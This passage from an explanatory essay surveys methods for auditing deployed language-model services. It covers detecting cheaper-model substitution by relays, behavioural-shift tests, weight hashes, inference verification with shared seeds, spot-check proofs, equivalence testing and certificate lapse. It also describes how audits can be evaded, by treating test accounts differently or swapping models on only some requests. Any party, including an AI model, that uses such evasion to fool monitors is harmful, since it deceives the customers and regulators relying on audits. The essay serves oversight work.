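A customer who buys access through a relay, a company that resells other firms' models, may only want to know whether the relay has substituted a cheaper model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies models by their answers to questions about obscure numerical facts. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and a model's answers about extremely obscure facts vary from one attempt to the next. A model answers some questions between these extremes consistently, sometimes with the same mistake every time, while other models answer them differently.

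The auditor collects such questions from the official service, then asks them again to measure how often the service disagrees with its earlier answers. The auditor then puts the questions to the relay and raises an alarm if the relay's answers disagree with the official ones more often than a cautious estimate of the official service's inconsistency would explain. The method caught all 155 substitutions of a model that was cheaper or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 44 trials with honest endpoints (16 initial and 28 later), which rules out only false-alarm rates above about 6.6% at 95% confidence. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six relay platforms. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the questions were ready.

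The method reports "SAME" whenever it finds too few disagreements to raise an alarm. One relay passed even though its answers for Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with the stored ones 5.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the official service.

Fang and colleagues designed their method to ignore changes in system prompts and temperature (which controls how random a model's word choices are). In 30 trials with the correct model under varied settings, it raised no alarms, while Model Equality Testing raised 29. Fang and colleagues count these as false alarms, which is right for a customer worried about model substitution. But if an audit finding depends on the system prompt, the auditor needs an alarm when the prompt changes, and this method would not raise one. The method compares a relay with the official service, so it also can't detect a change that the official provider makes and the relay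 passes on, unless the auditor has kept answers from before the change.

A regulator may instead care about one behaviour, such as how toxic a model's replies are. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give the same prompts to the certified version and the current one, and a program scores each reply from 0 to 1. The test works like a series of bets, starting with $1, that the two sets of scores differ. A neural network trained on earlier scores chooses each bet, and the test raises an alarm if the money reaches $20. If the scores have the same distribution, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit on false alarms holds even if the regulator looks at the results after every batch and continues for as long as it likes. An ordinary test that someone repeats until it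 finds a change will eventually raise a false alarm.

In experiments with three open models, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The test usually needed a few hundred prompts to detect versions that Richter and colleagues had fine-tuned to remove their safety training. For the Llama version closest to the original, it raised an alarm within 2,000 samples in almost 80% of runs. A pass is evidence only about the behaviour that the program scores. If the program scores only toxicity, a model could become more willing to help with weapons and still pass because its toxicity stayed the same.

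### Checking the computation itself

If two models have identical weights and run on the same software with the same settings, they behave the same on every input, including untested ones. Models with different weights can also behave the same, so identical weights are a stricter requirement than identical behaviour. Whether the weights are identical is easy to check where the provider allows it. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a content hash, a short code calculated from its files, and Abraham and Bucknall note that an evaluator can use this code to confirm later that the version has not changed by a single bit.

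However, comparing weights checks only the model, not the system prompt, tools, memory or router that are also part of the system people use. All three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code would have passed a check of the weights.

Checking that a provider used the stated weights for a given answer is harder than comparing files, because repeating the calculation rarely gives exactly the same result. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware and how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same input, even though it always chose its most likely next token.

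The method makes the comparison possible by having the provider and verifier use the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates all the random choices in an answer. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model, then adds the same random noise to the token scores that the provider should have added. This shows which token should have come next at each position. When the provider's token is different, the verifier measures how far its score fell below the expected token's score, then averages these shortfalls over many tokens. Honest runs agreed on more than 98% of tokens, and most of the remaining differences were near-ties.

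This method checks whether the provider followed a full specification, including weights, precision, sampling settings and seed. The verifier also needs the exact input, so the provider has to disclose any hidden system prompt. In tests, 300 tokens were enough to separate 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory at 8 bits, took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model running on a mixture of hardware, the standard score couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the stated 1.0.

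A verifier who cannot run the model needs evidence from the provider. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider publishes a commitment for each answer, a short code that fixes every intermediate value in the calculation so that the provider can't change those values later. The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer and asks for its value and the values that feed into it. After checking the arithmetic against the agreed weights, the verifier picks one of the neurons that supplied those values and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. Checking single neurons at random would work badly because two models' values tend to differ mainly in the late layers. A full path always includes those layers, and it ends at the user's own input, which the provider cannot invent.

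Producing this evidence takes milliseconds, compared with about 15 minutes for a full cryptographic proof with a model of 13 billion parameters. The guarantee is weaker, because a full proof covers every step, while this method is meant to detect a model whose outputs differ substantially from the right one's. In experiments with image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, it caught every model that behaved very differently, but it is not guaranteed to catch a close copy. It also reveals some of the model's internal values, which a provider that keeps its model secret might refuse to disclose.

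### Failing to find a difference

Most of these tests pass a service by default and raise an alarm only on strong evidence that it has changed. A tester who collects little data will seldom have such evidence, so if a pass counted as a certificate, the easiest way to get one would be to run a small test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers that used Model Equality Testing, warns that a pass does not certify faithful serving, since the test compares only the sampled prompts.

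Richter and colleagues' test lets the tester set a tolerance for small changes, but this doesn't solve the problem. The starting assumption is still that the service is acceptable, and the test raises an alarm only if there is strong evidence that the change exceeds the tolerance.

An equivalence test instead assumes that the service and the audited system differ by at least some margin m, and certifies the service only if the data rule that out. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends this test for claims that a compressed model matches its original. The tester declares m in advance, gives both models the same questions, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference in their scores. The models pass only if the whole interval lies between −m and +m. A small sample widens the interval, which makes the models more likely to fail.

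Singh compared two 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 maths problems. Their average scores were 74.28% and 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 percentage points. But one copy was right and the other wrong on 17.66% of the problems, and these disagreements mostly cancelled out. With that much disagreement in a single run of 1,000 problems, the confidence interval extends about 2.2 points either side of the observed gap, so it could not fit within a margin of ±2 points even if the two scores were identical.

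The number of questions needed is roughly

n = (1.645 + z)² × p / m²,

where p is the share of questions on which the models disagree and z depends on how often a truly equal pair should pass. Singh uses z = 0.842 for an 80% chance, which gives 2,730 questions for a margin of 2 points. That value is right for a one-sided test, which rules out only that the new version is worse. To rule out a difference in either direction, the result has to clear both ends of the margin. With 2,730 questions a truly equal pair would do so only about 60% of the time, and an 80% chance takes z = 1.282 and about 3,780 questions.

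The margin has to suit the finding, and 2 percentage points is far too wide for rare harms. Suppose both versions cause harm in one session in 10,000, but in different sessions, and the auditor wants to rule out a doubling. Then p, the share of pairs in which the versions differ, is 0.0002, and the margin m is 0.0001. Even the one-sided test then needs more than 120,000 pairs of sessions. Published claims of equivalence rarely include a margin. Singh examined 16 claims that compressed models were equivalent to their originals, and none had a margin declared in advance.

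Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, similarly put the burden of proof on a live service. Customers can pay for a model to reason longer before it answers. If a relay cuts this reasoning short, the answers still come from the right model, so tests of the model's identity don't cover the change. Zhang and colleagues send each problem twice in random order, once at the paid level of effort and once at a lower one. They start by assuming that the relay treats both requests alike, so each answer is equally likely to be the better one. Under that assumption, the paid level would win seven times in a row with a probability of 1 in 128.

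The method limits false certificates to 5%, and in a controlled trial it wrongly certified 3.7% of the services that had cut the effort. Six of seven commercial relays failed on at least one model. A relay can fail without cheating, because the method could certify only 20 of the 27 models tried. A pass shows that the higher setting gets better treatment, but not that it gets everything the customer paid for.

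### Dishonest providers

Tests that sample a service's answers assume that the provider treats the tester like any other customer. A provider that wanted to pass could treat the tester differently, and sampling more answers from a test account can't rule this out. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to use ordinary-looking requests, but say they have not tried it against a provider that fully knows the method. It is also harder to catch a provider that swaps the model for only some requests. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, a relay had to divert between 15% and 55% of its requests, depending on the models, before their method caught it 95% of the time.

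Evidence attached to real users' answers offers better protection. Karvonen and colleagues' method lets an auditor check an answer after the provider has sent it. The auditor could therefore pick sessions at random from ordinary traffic, if the users agree and the provider has recorded the seeds. The provider then has to follow the specification in every session the auditor might pick. Legal access matters too. Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking, so that providers cannot use their terms of service to block independent tests.

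### When a certificate should lapse

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a certificate as a lower bound on a system's reliability, together with the assumptions behind it and its scope. The scope consists of the mix of tasks, the model versions and the topology, meaning how the agents are connected. The certificate does not apply outside this scope, so it does not carry over to a new task mix, an upgraded model or a different topology.

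Topology is on the list because a system can become less reliable even if every part is as good as before. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another that ran the same model. Both agents failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures. A provider that replaced an independent reviewer with another copy of the writer could therefore weaken the safeguard, even if the new reviewer scored just as well on its own.

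For an AI product, the scope should also name the system prompt, tools, memory, numerical precision, safety classifiers and routing rules, since providers can change any of these without changing the model version. When one changes, the certificate lapses because the audit no longer covers the product, though the product may still be safe.

Requiring a new audit after every prompt edit would be impractical, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest three levels of response. A large change in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the prompt or router would require disclosure. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. Disclosure alone is not enough when a certificate depends on the changed component. A reasonable middle course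 is to suspend the certificate until the new version passes an equivalence test, with a declared margin, on the behaviour it covers.

Certificates also need an expiry date, because some changes go unnoticed. If a monthly test detects a certain change 77% of the time and its results are independent, the chance of missing that change three times in a row is about 1%. But a test can miss a change every month if it cannot detect that kind of change, as happened with the rank-based test and some 8-bit copies.

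Companies that build products on someone else's model can make renewal part of their release process. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) propose "compatibility gates" that block an update until it meets set standards in each category of risk. In their exploratory trials, tests aimed at particular risks revealed problems that overall scores had missed. Comparing each new version with the audited one, not just the previous one, requires that the provider keep the audited version available or that the auditor have saved enough of its answers. If a service is accessed through a name like "deepseek-chat", which the provider points to each new release, the audited version may already be gone.
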